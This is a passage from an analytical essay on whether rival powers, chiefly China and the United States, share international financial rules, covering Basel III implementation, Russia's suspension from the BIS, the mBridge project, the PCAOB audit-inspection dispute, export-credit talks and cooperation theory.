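Bowman defended the deviations as adjustments to American law and markets. US law forbids regulators from basing risk weights on credit ratings, so the proposal uses another method to give sound companies that are not publicly traded a lower weight. She added that the biggest deviation would make the American rules stricter, because banks could no longer use their own models for credit risk at all.

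That is a fair response to the claim that the United States is abandoning bank regulation, but it would not help much in a peer review, because reviewers give no credit for strict rules, as China found in 2013. If the final rule keeps the trading provisions and the reviewers agree with Barr that those provisions are material, the United States could get a lower grade in the next review of risk-weighted assets than the "largely compliant" it received in 2014. But Barr may be using "material" more loosely than the reviewers do.

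The 4.8% cut in capital is a poor measure of how far the United States is moving from Basel. A week before the vote, Bowman (2026) said in a speech, *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*, that the Basel part of the package would slightly raise the largest banks' requirements. Much of the cut comes from the surcharge on systemically important banks, which Barr expected to fall by $33 billion, or 3.8% of those banks' common equity requirements. The American surcharge has long been stricter than Basel's, partly because it also counts a bank's reliance on short-term funding that can disappear in a panic. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reported that six American banks now face a higher surcharge at home than under the Basel method. A regulator can cut such a surcharge substantially and still meet the international minimum.

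China did something similar in 2024, when it relaxed some rules that were stricter than Basel's. Officials in both countries had set requirements above the minimum, decided that they cost too much, and moved back towards the common standard. The weaker American treatment of trading is different because it would fall below that standard.

At the March vote, Bowman and Barr argued about lending, growth and the risk of another crisis, and neither mentioned China. Barr did give a reason for compliance that Chinese officials would have recognised, which was that foreign regulators should see American banks as subject to strong enough rules. He also feared a "race to the bottom" if other countries copied the American version. Such a race would probably begin in Europe, where banks compete most directly with Wall Street.

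### Britain and the European Union waited for Washington

The European Union brought most of the final reforms into force in January 2025, two years late. It postponed the rules on trading twice, by a year each time, to January 2027. The European Commission said it did not want European banks to face tougher rules than their international competitors while the American plans were unclear. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed its whole package several times. In January 2025 it set the start date at January 2027, also to wait for the American plans to become clearer, and it later delayed the new rules on banks' own trading models by another year.

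| | Final Basel III reforms, due January 2023 |
|---|---|
| China | In force since January 2024 |
| European Union | Mostly in force since January 2025, trading rules postponed to January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Due in January 2027, with rules on banks' own trading models a year later |
| United States | Proposed in 2023 and again in 2026, no final rule by 1 December 2026 |

Worldwide, the new rules on trading have also lagged well behind the other reforms. By 30 September 2026, according to the Basel Committee, the revised rules on credit risk and operational risk and the output floor were in force in around 85% of member jurisdictions. The Committee gives the share for the trading rules only as "more than 40%". The 47% of members that had finished all the reforms, including those on trading, are probably nine of 19 jurisdictions, with the European Union counted as one and Russia left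 out.

The Committee expects the reforms to be nearly complete by the first half of 2027, because almost all members have told their banks to apply them by April of that year. It allows for a "few exceptions", likely including the United States. R Street Institute expected the American rules to phase in from 2027 at the earliest. When the largest trading centre is also the slowest to apply the reforms, members that follow the timetable may still worry that their banks are at a disadvantage, a problem Basel I was meant to solve in 1988.

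China did not wait for the United States before adopting the new trading rules. Chinese banks trade far less than the big American ones, so the rules probably cost them less and the American delay mattered less to them. China has become more reliable on timing than the powers that used to run the Committee, and the most serious threat to the common standard now comes from disagreements among Western allies.

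### American doubts about international bodies

Some American politicians object to the Committee itself as well as to its rules. In January 2017 Patrick McHenry, a senior Republican on the House Financial Services Committee, told the Federal Reserve to stop negotiating in international financial bodies until the new president had nominated officials to put American interests first. Janet Yellen, the Fed's chair, replied that it had the legal authority to take part and that the resulting standards did not bind the United States. American officials agreed to the final Basel III reforms that December.

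The objection grew stronger in Donald Trump's second term. In January 2025, three days before he took office, the Federal Reserve left a network of central banks concerned with climate risk. In February Trump ordered a review of American membership in international organisations. In April Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the United States should do its own analysis rather than hand decisions about bank capital to international bodies. In January 2026 Trump announced withdrawal from 66 international organisations, but the International Monetary Fund and the Basel Committee were not among them.

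Bowman came closest to threatening that the United States would leave. In March 2026 she said she would question whether it should take part if the Committee demanded "blind adherence" without regard for national differences. The Committee cannot demand that, since it can only publish a grade, and Bowman said that it recognises the need for flexibility. On the same day she presented the package as a step towards "fulfilling the U.S. commitment" to the 2017 agreement.

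American participation therefore looks fairly safe for now, though the country's commitment is weak. The Committee has survived American suspicion partly because it requires little of its members. If it could order a country to change its rules, critics in Washington would have a much better argument for leaving.

### Russia's disappearance from the reviews

Russia joined the Committee in the same enlargement as China. After it annexed Crimea in March 2014, United States and European Union sanctions cut Russia's big state banks off from much of their long-term borrowing abroad. The Basel Committee's schedule shows that it still published peer reviews of Russia's capital and liquidity rules in March 2016, and Russia continued to report its follow-up measures in 2018 and 2019.

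Within days of the full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, however, Western governments froze the Russian central bank reserves they could reach. On 10 March the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, confirmed that it had suspended the Russian central bank's access to all BIS services, meetings and other activities. It said it was following the sanctions that applied to it and would not let anyone use it to get round them. Russia's central bank is also its bank regulator and its only representative on the Committee, so the suspension shut out the whole Russian delegation.

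The Committee does not appear to have expelled Russia. Its latest figures omit Russia because, according to a footnote, the country's status "has not been updated since end-September 2021". The Committee never published reviews of Russia's rules on stable funding or large exposures, although it says that round of reviews covered all members. Neither of its timetables for the next reviews includes Russia.

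Russia's case suggests how far relations can worsen before technical cooperation ends. Cooperation continued for years after Russia annexed Crimea and governments sanctioned its commercial banks, but stopped within weeks once they had sanctioned its central bank. The quality of Russia's rules was not a factor. By contrast, Russia kept its seat in the G20, where other members, including China, opposed its exclusion.

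China would be much harder to cut off. Its central bank has a seat on the BIS board, and a safety regime for the world's most important banks would make little sense without the five Chinese ones. But if Western governments imposed similar sanctions on China's central bank, for example during a war over Taiwan, the BIS would face the same legal problem as in 2022, and good grades would not protect China.

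### The BIS leaves a payments project

A second break involved China directly, though it concerned payments rather than bank safety. A company that pays a supplier abroad usually relies on a chain of banks that hold accounts with each other. If the payment is in dollars, it normally passes through a bank in the United States. The chain is slow and expensive, but it lets the American government enforce sanctions by ordering banks under its jurisdiction to stop a payment.

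The mBridge project was an attempt to replace the chain with a shared digital ledger. Central banks issue digital versions of their currencies on it, which commercial banks use to pay each other directly. A Chinese importer could pay a supplier in the United Arab Emirates in digital yuan without involving an American bank. The BIS developed the platform from 2021 with the central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the Emirates. Saudi Arabia's central bank joined in June 2024, when the platform was ready for early users.

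On 31 October 2024 Agustín Carstens, the head of the BIS, announced that the BIS was leaving mBridge. He said the project had "graduated" after four years of BIS involvement and the partners could now carry on alone. He denied that the project had failed or that politics was behind the decision. He also said that mBridge was not the "BRICS Bridge", a payment system Russia was promoting to the BRICS group of emerging economies, and that the BIS did not work with countries under sanctions.

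Carstens's explanation is plausible, since the BIS often hands prototypes over to central banks, but the timing makes it hard to accept as the full explanation. Vladimir Putin had argued for alternatives to the dollar at a BRICS summit in Russia the week before, and Bloomberg had then reported that the BIS was discussing whether to end the project. Carstens had also said that the platform was still years away from full operation, which makes it odd that the BIS handed it over then. The BIS meanwhile continued with Agorá, another project on cross-border payments, whose partners include the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the central banks of Britain, Japan and South Korea, but not China's. These facts suggest that fear of helping countries evade sanctions played a part, though they don't prove that anyone pressed the BIS to leave.

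China and its partners have kept the platform running since the BIS left the project. Lu Lei, a deputy governor of China's central bank, wrote in December 2025 that it had handled more than 4,000 payments worth about 387 billion yuan, or roughly $55 billion. That is tiny compared with the world's dollar payments, but about 95% of the value was in digital yuan, according to Lu.

### Is the work protected, or merely harmless?

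One explanation for the Committee's survival is that its work is insulated from politics. Central bankers and supervisors discuss matters there that few politicians follow. The reviews of Russia in 2016 and China in 2019 support this view, because both took place during serious disputes between governments, and the new rules of October 2026 support it too.

A less comfortable explanation is that rival governments do not interfere with the work because nothing they regard as vital depends on it. The United States is not threatened by strong Chinese banks, and it could suffer losses if they were weak. Bank regulators also learn very little from each other's rule books that could help in a conflict. If so, cooperation should end when a technical matter begins to affect one state's power over another. That happened when the Russian central bank's access to the BIS conflicted with sanctions, and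 it may well have happened with mBridge.

Both explanations predict the same outcome for bank capital in ordinary times, so China's continued participation does not show which is right. Russia and mBridge are more informative because security was at stake in both cases. The BIS did not stay involved in either, despite the technical character of the work and the habit of cooperation among central bankers. This favours the second explanation, but there are only two cases. Russia's involved a full-scale war, and mBridge was building a payment system rather than agreeing minimum rules.

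Calling the Committee's work "harmless" also understates the stakes. Bank capital matters a great deal to the countries that regulate it, and the American dispute over the final reforms involves tens of billions of dollars. Governments can cooperate on it because each keeps control of its own rules and can depart from the standard when the burden seems too great. The United States is now using that freedom more openly than China.

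## Where has China refused common financial rules or foreign inspection?

China has been much less willing to accept common rules or foreign inspection in some other parts of finance. For more than a decade it kept American inspectors away from the firms that audit Chinese companies, and it gave way only when those companies risked being delisted from US stock exchanges. It never joined the agreement that limits subsidised export loans, and eight years of talks on a wider agreement failed. It also showed little enthusiasm for international standards on shadow banking. All three disputes overlapped with China's quick adoption of Basel III, so a general change in its attitude to foreign rules cannot explain why it accepted some and resisted others.

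### Why American inspectors wanted Chinese audit papers

A company that sells shares in New York must publish accounts audited by an independent accounting firm. In 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the auditors. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Any firm that audits a US-listed company must register with the PCAOB and let it inspect the firm's work, even if the firm is in Shanghai.

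The inspectors choose some of the firm's audits and read the working papers, the auditor's record of what it checked. These papers include bank confirmations, contracts, invoices and interview notes. If a company reports 500 million yuan in the bank, the papers should show how the auditor made sure the money was there. Such an inspection is far more intrusive than a Basel peer review, in which officials mainly compare published rules.

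The PCAOB could not properly inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In the 13 months to September 2021, 15 of these firms signed the audit reports of 191 public companies, which were worth about $1.9 trillion in total across all exchanges (PCAOB 2021). The SEC noted in 2021 that authorities in a few countries had denied access, but by that December the PCAOB's acting chair was contrasting China with the cooperation the board received "everywhere else in the world".

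### State secrets and sovereignty

One of Chinese officials' two objections was that the audit papers might contain state secrets. DLA Piper (2022) lists this claim among the positions that had frustrated earlier inspections. A state oil company's auditor may hold details of the company's reserves and government contracts, and an internet company's auditor may hold user data. Chinese law defines state secrets broadly, so an accounting firm that handed papers to foreigners without permission risked prosecution.

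China also saw inspections by foreign officials on its territory as infringing its sovereignty. A 2009 rule required auditors to keep the working papers of overseas-listed companies on the mainland and gave Chinese regulators the lead in any inspection. A revised securities law, in force from March 2020, barred foreign regulators from directly investigating or collecting evidence in China.

An account republished by NetEase dates the PCAOB's first efforts on the mainland to 2007 and says the board inspected a few small firms in Hong Kong until the authorities blocked it completely after 2010. A 2013 memorandum let the board request papers for investigations of suspected misconduct, but not for routine inspections. Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022) describes years of further negotiation. The PCAOB complained that Chinese authorities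 would give access only under a cooperation agreement and then took positions that prevented any such agreement from being completed or carried out. That is one side's account, but it is undisputed that China offered to talk for more than a decade and allowed no full inspection.

### The threat to delist Chinese companies

In April 2020 Luckin, a coffee chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted that staff had invented a large part of its sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. The Act requires the PCAOB to decide whether a foreign authority is preventing it from inspecting and investigating auditors "completely". If the PCAOB finds that this is so for three years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in the shares of every company that uses the affected auditors.

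The law penalized the auditors' clients instead of the auditors. It also required the SEC to impose the penalty, so Chinese negotiators could not hope that American officials would waive it to protect Wall Street's business. The PCAOB made its first finding against China and Hong Kong in December 2021, and two more would have led to a ban in 2024.

China's behaviour changed in the spring of 2022. In March the SEC began naming the companies at risk, and the PCAOB opened three investigations of Chinese and Hong Kong audit firms. In April the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the country's stock market regulator, started arranging the handover of the requested documents and proposed dropping the 2009 clause that gave Chinese regulators the lead in inspections. On 12 August five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, said they would leave the New York Stock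 Exchange. The companies cited costs and low trading volumes, but their departure also reduced the number of sensitive audits Americans could ask to see.

### Two accounts of one agreement

The PCAOB, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. According to the August PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), it had three main terms:

- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and suspected violations to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities.
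- Its staff can see complete working papers and keep what they need.
- They can interview and take testimony from anyone involved in the audits.

Chinese officials described the same text differently. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022), the CSRC stressed that the deal was based on equivalence and let each country's regulators inspect relevant firms in the other. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* compares the accounts in more detail on interviews and state secrets, and Hogan Lovells does so on the handling of papers.

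| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Working papers | Inspectors see everything, with no redactions | Chinese regulators collect the papers and pass them on |
| Interviews | Investigators question witnesses directly and make their own transcripts | Chinese authorities "take part in and assist in" the interviews |
| Sensitive data | Inspectors can view a limited set of restricted data, including personal information, under a special procedure | The papers do not generally contain state secrets, and special procedures cover restricted data |

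These accounts are compatible, because Chinese officials can be present while American inspectors ask the questions, and can pass on documents without removing anything. The agreement gave the PCAOB the access it needed under American law and let China say that its own regulators had stayed involved.

The last row suggests that China's earlier objection was much broader than necessary, if working papers do not usually contain state secrets. But Davis Polk expected audited companies to help decide whether the information they gave their auditors contained secrets. A company could then keep a sensitive document out of the papers before an inspector arrived. The PCAOB could check for blacked-out pages, but it would have more trouble noticing that a document had never been in the file. Its main protection is that an auditor without enough evidence gets a bad inspection report.

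### What the inspectors saw and found

The PCAOB tested the agreement before accepting it. According to its December *FACT SHEET* (2022), it sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November to inspect two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. It chose the kinds of audits that China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries.

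The inspectors started with five audits. At each firm, they added an audit in which the firm had done part of the work for another auditor, and they added one more after a firm disclosed new information on the first day. Adding audits halfway through was a good test of access, because nobody could have prepared those files weeks in advance. The staff read thousands of pages, and the PCAOB reported that the Chinese authorities withheld and redacted nothing. The authorities also handed over documents for the PCAOB to keep, on both dates it had set, and produced the witnesses it had asked for. On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its finding against China, which reset the count towards a trading ban, according to CCH.

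In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four audits it had examined at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. A serious deficiency means that the auditor did not have enough evidence to support its opinion on the accounts or on the company's financial controls, though the accounts may still be accurate. The inspectors could not have found these deficiencies by reading China's auditing standards. But eight audits, chosen partly because they were risky, are weak evidence about the average Chinese audit, and the PCAOB had found similar problems in first inspections elsewhere.

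The two firms audited 40% of the market, and the PCAOB expected to have inspected firms with 99% of it by the end of 2023. The PCAOB's *All International Updates* records fines of $7.9 million on three China-based firms and four individuals in November 2023. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reported that the board had revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm, Centurion ZD, over its audit work for Luckin and two other companies. So China had accepted foreign inspectors who could punish firms for what they found, a power that Basel reviewers lack.

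### Did the threat work?

The PCAOB credits the 2020 law for its access. The board had reason to flatter Congress, which created it and wrote the law, but the timing supports the claim. China had refused full inspections for more than a decade, under several American presidents, and agreed less than two years after the law passed. It also agreed when relations were bad, in the same month that it held large military exercises around Taiwan in response to a visit by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives.

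The threat of delisting was serious but not overwhelming. The $1.9 trillion is the companies' total value, which delisting would not have destroyed. Several of the largest, including Alibaba, already had shares in Hong Kong and could have moved their trading there. But smaller companies had fewer alternatives, and China's technology sector had just lost much of its value, so Beijing had reason to avoid another shock to investors.

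China also gave up less than it would have in 2020. The PCAOB had accepted the special procedure for restricted data and inspected in Hong Kong, and some of the most sensitive companies were leaving New York. The threat probably brought China to an agreement, and these changes made it easier to accept. Nobody outside the negotiations can say whether China would have signed without these changes.

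At the end of December 2022, two weeks after the PCAOB declared success, Congress raised the pressure again by cutting the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

### Where the audit agreement stands in 2026

The agreement has lasted four years but has critics in Washington. In February 2026 SEC chair Paul Atkins told a Senate committee that the PCAOB's new members would look into how robust its access was. *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) described suspicions that China might be gaming the deal. The suspicion is plausible because so much depends on what goes into the working papers, but Atkins announced an inquiry, not a finding. The board must consider at least once a year whether a new finding is justified, according to the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. The board had no finding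 in effect at the end of 2025.

In October 2026 the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first visit there by a head of the board. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reported that he watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a vice finance minister in Beijing. The inspectors of 2022 had worked in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland. According to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), the American side said it would not lower its standards in China and that cooperation depended on continued full access.

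### Subsidised export loans

Governments often help their exporters by lending to foreign customers. Suppose a country orders a power station for $100 million, pays 15% at once and borrows the other $85 million, repaying it in ten equal yearly instalments. It would pay about $23.4 million in interest at a rate of 5%, but about $14 million at 3%. A state bank that offers the lower rate in effect cuts the price by more than $9 million, so a rival manufacturer may lose the order even if its power station is better.

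If every government does this, the subsidies largely cancel out and taxpayers bear the cost. Western governments therefore agreed limits in 1978, under an arrangement hosted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. The arrangement sets minimum interest rates, insurance premiums and down payments, and maximum repayment periods. Its members also tell each other about their terms. Like the Basel standards, it is not a treaty. The United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea take part, but China does not.

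By the 2010s China had become one of the largest providers of such loans, possibly the largest. Much of the money came from the Export-Import Bank of China and China Development Bank, two policy banks that China's Basel III capital rules don't cover. In February 2012, when then vice-president Xi Jinping visited Washington, the United States and China agreed to work with other major lenders on new guidelines, aiming to finish by 2014.

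The negotiators began with ships and medical equipment and later tried to write general rules for all sectors. They struggled to agree on which Chinese lenders the rules should cover and how much each government should disclose. China Development Bank presented itself as a commercial lender, and a rule that left it out would have missed a large share of Chinese finance. In November 2020 the United States, the European Union and other participants suspended the technical talks without agreeing on even the basic terms.

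China had a seat from the start, as it did when the Basel Committee drew up Basel III, so it could not complain that others had written these rules without it, as it could about the OECD arrangement. Foreign inspectors would not have visited its banks either. But China had a lot to lose from the rules, because cheap loans helped its companies win contracts for railways, power stations and telecoms networks abroad, and its state banks had the money to keep lending. Disclosure would also have weakened its bargaining position, since borrowers could have compared terms and asked for the best ones.

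The other governments had little to offer China in return or to threaten it with. They could match Chinese terms, which the OECD arrangement allows, but only by spending their own money. The United States was in an especially weak position because its Export-Import Bank could not approve large loans for most of the time between July 2015 and May 2019, first because Congress let its authority lapse and then because its board had too few members. World Trade Organization rules restrict export subsidies and bind China, but a country bringing a case has to prove the loan terms, which the lenders rarely publish.

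### Standards on shadow banking

In 2011 the G20 and the Financial Stability Board began an effort to regulate lending outside the banks more closely. Beijing was not enthusiastic, and Knaack cites work by Chinese scholars and officials who tried to show that the international approach did not suit domestic conditions. China had gone beyond the Basel III standards, but Knaack thought it unlikely to do the same with the new ones. He argues that tighter rules would have hurt borrowers as well as lenders, and that compliance would have done little for China's standing abroad, so he expected opponents of reform in China to have the advantage.

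He calls this analysis preliminary and does not estimate the cost or the reputation at stake. The case is also the mildest of the three, because China did not refuse scrutiny. The Financial Stability Board published a peer review in 2015 that covered China's oversight of lending outside the banks. In 2018 China restricted much of that lending under its own rules, after officials had come to see the risks as a danger at home. Its earlier reluctance therefore came from wanting to choose when and how to regulate the sector, not from a settled objection to regulating it.

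### How the cases compare with Basel

The table divides the audit dispute in two, because the American law changed what was at stake.

| | How deeply outsiders look | Security or secrecy | Cost to China | What outsiders can withhold | China's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel III capital rules | Published rules, with some bank data from the regulator | Not a major issue | Low, since the big banks already had the capital | Reputation and some goodwill towards Chinese banks | Adopted on time |
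| Audit inspections before the 2020 law | Working papers on individual companies | State secrets and sovereignty | Loss of control over sensitive papers, exposure of weak audits | Little that they were willing to use | Refused |
| Audit inspections since 2022 | The same papers, with a special procedure for restricted data | The same concerns, managed by agreed procedures | Somewhat lower | Access to US stock markets | Accepted |
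| Export loans | Terms that lenders would have to disclose | Mainly commercial secrecy | High, through lost contracts | Very little | No agreement |
| Shadow-banking standards | Policies and statistics | Not a major issue | High in the early 2010s | A little reputation | Cool, then domestic rules |

The audit dispute is the most informative case, because the audit papers and the objections stayed much the same while the penalty for refusing rose sharply. It shows that China can drop a security objection, or at least agree to manage it, when the penalty is high enough. The depth of scrutiny does not by itself explain what China accepts and refuses either. China accepted the most intrusive inspections in the table but rejected export-loan rules that would have required no inspection of its files.

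China's decisions fit better with how burdensome each rule was and how much leverage outsiders had. China adopted rules that were easy to meet, such as Basel III, without much pressure. It held back when rules were burdensome and outsiders had little to withhold. Its acceptance of the debt requirement for the world's most important banks is harder to fit in, because that rule was burdensome, although China got six extra years to comply.

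So few cases can't rule out other explanations, though. A single government enforced the audit rules through its own law, whereas the Basel Committee and the export-loan negotiators needed many countries to agree. Different parts of the Chinese state also handled each case. The CSRC wanted companies to keep their access to foreign capital, and the banking regulator wanted stricter rules for its own reasons, but the policy banks that made export loans had nothing obvious to gain from limits on those loans. Perhaps China accepts a rule when the agency responsible wants it, however much the rule harms the country.

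The role of security is especially hard to separate from the other factors. State secrets were central only in the audit dispute, which also involved the deepest scrutiny and the strongest threat. The table has no case in which China raised a serious security objection and the scrutiny was shallow. It has only one in which China raised such an objection and outsiders had nothing to withhold, which is the audit dispute before 2020, when China refused.

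The entries for cost are also weaker evidence than they look. Before China gave its answer, nobody measured what export-loan limits or shadow-banking standards would cost it. Observers infer the cost partly from China's reluctance, so cost will tend to fit as an explanation for that reluctance even if it wasn't the reason.

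## When do rival powers accept common rules, and how much can this case prove?

The Basel case shows that rival powers sometimes accept common technical rules. It is much weaker evidence that they would do so where national security is at stake, because China and the United States would probably have cooperated on bank capital whether or not they were willing to cooperate on security.

### The argument, premise by premise

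People who cite Basel as a precedent rarely spell out the argument. In full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. China and the United States are rivals.
2. Both accepted the same banking standards.
3. Both let other countries review their rules.
4. The acceptance was real.
5. Therefore rivals can share rules in other technical fields.

China and the United States are rivals today, but they were less so when China made its main commitments between 2009 and 2013, well before the first big American tariffs. The years since 2018 provide better evidence about rivals, but less of it: two reviews published in 2019 and China's adoption of the final Basel III reforms.

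The second premise holds for the 2010 version of Basel III. Both countries also agreed to the 2017 reforms, but only China has put them into force. Countries can also accept a rule for different reasons. Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, argues that most of the convergence in financial rules in the 1980s and 1990s was not "cooperative". In her account, the dominant financial centres, chiefly the United States, chose rules that suited them, and other countries adjusted because holding out would have left them worse off. China helped to negotiate Basel III but apparently had little influence on the text. A rising power's adoption of a rule that the established powers wanted anyway is weaker evidence of cooperation than a bargain in which both rivals give something up.

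Both countries submitted to peer review, but the reviewers examined only their written rules and could not punish anyone. The evidence that China really accepted the rules is mixed. China changed its law, and its large banks probably hold the capital the law requires, but Baoshang and some other small banks did not.

If "can" means only that rivalry does not rule out common rules, one genuine case is enough to show that rivals can share them, but hardly anyone denies this. Advocates of common rules in another field need to show that rivals would probably accept them there. For that, the field must resemble bank capital in whatever made cooperation possible.

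### Coordination and cheating

Theorists distinguish problems in which countries want to match each other from problems in which each gains by breaking its word. Simmons treats these as the two ends of a range. The numbers in the next two tables are invented. In each cell, the first number is country A's payoff and the second is country B's, and higher is better.

In a coordination problem, both countries want a common standard but may disagree about which one:

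| | B uses standard X | B uses standard Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses standard X | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses standard Y | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

A prefers X and B prefers Y, so they may haggle for years. But once they have settled on X, B gets a payoff of 2 by keeping to it and nothing by leaving, so nobody has to police the agreement.

In the other kind of problem, both countries promise to observe a costly limit:

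| | B keeps the limit | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A cheats | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more point by cheating, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both cheat and end up with 2 points each when they could have had 3. For the promise to hold, the expected penalty must exceed the one point gained by cheating. The penalty itself must therefore exceed 2 points if inspectors catch half of all cheating, and 10 points if they catch a tenth of it.

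Simmons expects international bodies to differ accordingly. Where countries have their own reasons to copy the leading financial centre, a body that spreads information and gives technical help is enough. Sometimes even that is unnecessary. Daimler-Benz had to restate its accounts under American rules to list its shares in New York, and did so even though this turned a 1993 profit of 615 million marks into a loss of 1.8 billion.

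When countries gain by refusing common rules, the body that sets them needs surveillance and some means of pressure. Her example is money laundering, where the more countries tighten their rules, the more business flows to those that still offer secrecy. Bankers in Liechtenstein complained that even a mild duty to report suspicious activity threatened the country's competitiveness. The United States first tried to act alone, with a law that allowed the president to shut uncooperative foreign banks out of the American clearing system, but this achieved little. In 1989 rich countries created the Financial Action Task Force, whose members examine each other's laws and efforts against money laundering. It can censure or expel a member, and it publishes a list of countries with seriously inadequate rules. For several years, Turkey was the only member where money laundering was not a crime, and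 it changed its law after the task force sanctioned it.

The Basel Committee manages with much weaker enforcement. It publishes grades but has no blacklist. On Simmons's reasoning, this suggests that most members have little to gain by openly abandoning the standard. A body with the same powers might fail completely if it had to stop governments from cheating.

### Which problem does bank capital resemble?

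Simmons places bank capital near the coordination end. A bank cannot easily tell whether another bank is sound, so it looks at whether that bank's home country follows a recognised standard. In 1995 the governor of Australia's central bank said that once the G10 countries had adopted capital requirements, others faced "considerable" market pressure to follow. By 1994, 92% of 129 countries surveyed reported using a Basel-like method of weighting risks, although most had played no part in writing it. Walter found almost no countries with official minimums below Basel's, whereas theories that stress cheating would predict many.

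But Basel I began more like a cheating problem, because regulators were reluctant to raise requirements alone. In 1987 the British and American authorities agreed on a joint standard. Walter describes a threat to exclude banks from countries that did not adopt similar rules, and says Japan and the Europeans won significant concessions in return. Simmons mentions only minor changes and puts more weight on market pressure. The recent delays in Britain and the European Union also look like a cheating problem, since both feared their banks would lose business if they moved before the United States.

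Governments can also cheat without changing the written rules, by letting banks hide bad loans. Walter gives the example of Indonesia after the Asian crisis of 1997 and 1998. Banks there were hiding many of their bad loans and reported average capital ratios of around 20%, compared with about 12% for American banks.

The written rules resemble a coordination problem, while the way supervisors apply them is closer to a cheating problem. The Basel reviews therefore confirmed that China had adopted the written rules, the part of the agreement it had least reason to break.

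Even secret cheating on bank capital is less tempting than in the second table, because much of the damage is to the cheating country itself. A government that lets its banks hide losses gets more lending for a few years but may then have to pay for a rescue, as China did with Baoshang. A state that secretly exceeded a weapons limit would not face this risk.

China's behaviour does not fit either table well. In both, a country has good reason to follow a rule only if its partner does too. But China implemented the final Basel III reforms without waiting for the United States, most likely because they cost its banks little and were useful at home. If China would have followed them whatever the United States did, its compliance is only weak evidence about cooperation between rivals.

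### Large markets and sham standards

Drezner's theory starts from the size of markets. Companies want to sell in the largest ones, so governments that control access to them can set rules for everyone else. In his 2007 book *All Politics Is Global*, these great powers were the United States and the European Union, and the result depended mainly on whether they agreed. The Internet Governance Project's *Drezner muffs internet governance* (2007), a review of the theory, sets out four outcomes:

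| Great powers | Other countries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Mostly go along | Harmonised standards that work |
| Agree | Resist | "Club" standards, which the great powers write in smaller bodies |
| Disagree | Line up behind one or the other | Rival standards |
| Disagree | Are divided among themselves | Sham standards, which nobody enforces |

According to Knaack, Drezner thought China was already a great power whose economic interests clearly diverged from those of the developed countries. He therefore expected global regulation to end in rival or sham standards. He was wrong about bank capital. China didn't promote a competing standard or treat the common one as meaningless, although the false accounts of some small banks come close to what he meant by a sham.

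Drezner's failed prediction is the most informative part of the case, because a serious theory gave reason to expect trouble and none came. But the failure does limited damage to the theory, since Knaack agrees with Drezner that market size and adjustment costs matter. China had a huge economy but a small share of cross-border banking, and its banks could meet Basel III cheaply. If Drezner had measured China's weight in international finance instead of its whole economy, he might have predicted the outcome correctly.

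Drezner soon became more optimistic about finance. In *The Irony of Global Economic Governance* (2012), he noted that regulators had negotiated Basel III in only two years and approved it despite fierce resistance from banks. He gave part of the credit to American leadership and financial power, since the United States accounted for 25% of global capital markets in 2010. That leadership has since lapsed, at least on the final reforms.

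Drezner was less optimistic about online platforms, where governments disagree deeply about what people may post. In *Why Global Platform Governance is a Sham* (2022), he applied the same theory to them and expected little more than token agreements. Even under the same theory, therefore, a country's willingness to share banking rules is a poor guide to its willingness to share rules in other fields.

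*Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?* (Kastner, Pearson and Rector, 2016) sets out a theory specifically about rising powers. China's approach to a common regime depends on how well it would do without the regime (its outside options) and whether the regime could work without China. If China's outside options are poor, it invests in the regime. If they are good and others can manage without China, it accepts the regime and leaves the work to them. If they are good but others cannot manage without China, it threatens to withhold support until it wins concessions (hold-up). Finance is one of the paper's two main examples, and the book version, Kastner (2020), describes China's course in financial governance as "from accept to hold-up".

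In 2010 the other members could have written Basel III without China. If Kastner and colleagues are right, China accepted Basel III partly because it had little leverage. It would probably bargain harder over rules that could not work without it. The rules on loss-absorbing debt fit this pattern, since they could hardly leave out China's biggest banks and China won six extra years to comply.

### Does it matter who gains more?

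In both payoff tables, each country cares only about its own score. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that states also worry about relative gains, because their security depends on how strong they are compared with others. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, Grieco predicts that a state will stay out of an arrangement, or leave it, if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when it would gain a great deal itself.

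Snidal replied in 1991 that this matters much less if the original problem is not a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country in the invented examples subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own. In the coordination problem, B's score under standard X drops from 2 to 0.5, but B still has reason to stay because leaving would give it zero. In the cheating problem, the reward for cheating rises from 1 point to 2, so keeping the agreement would require inspectors to catch more cheats or penalties to be heavier.

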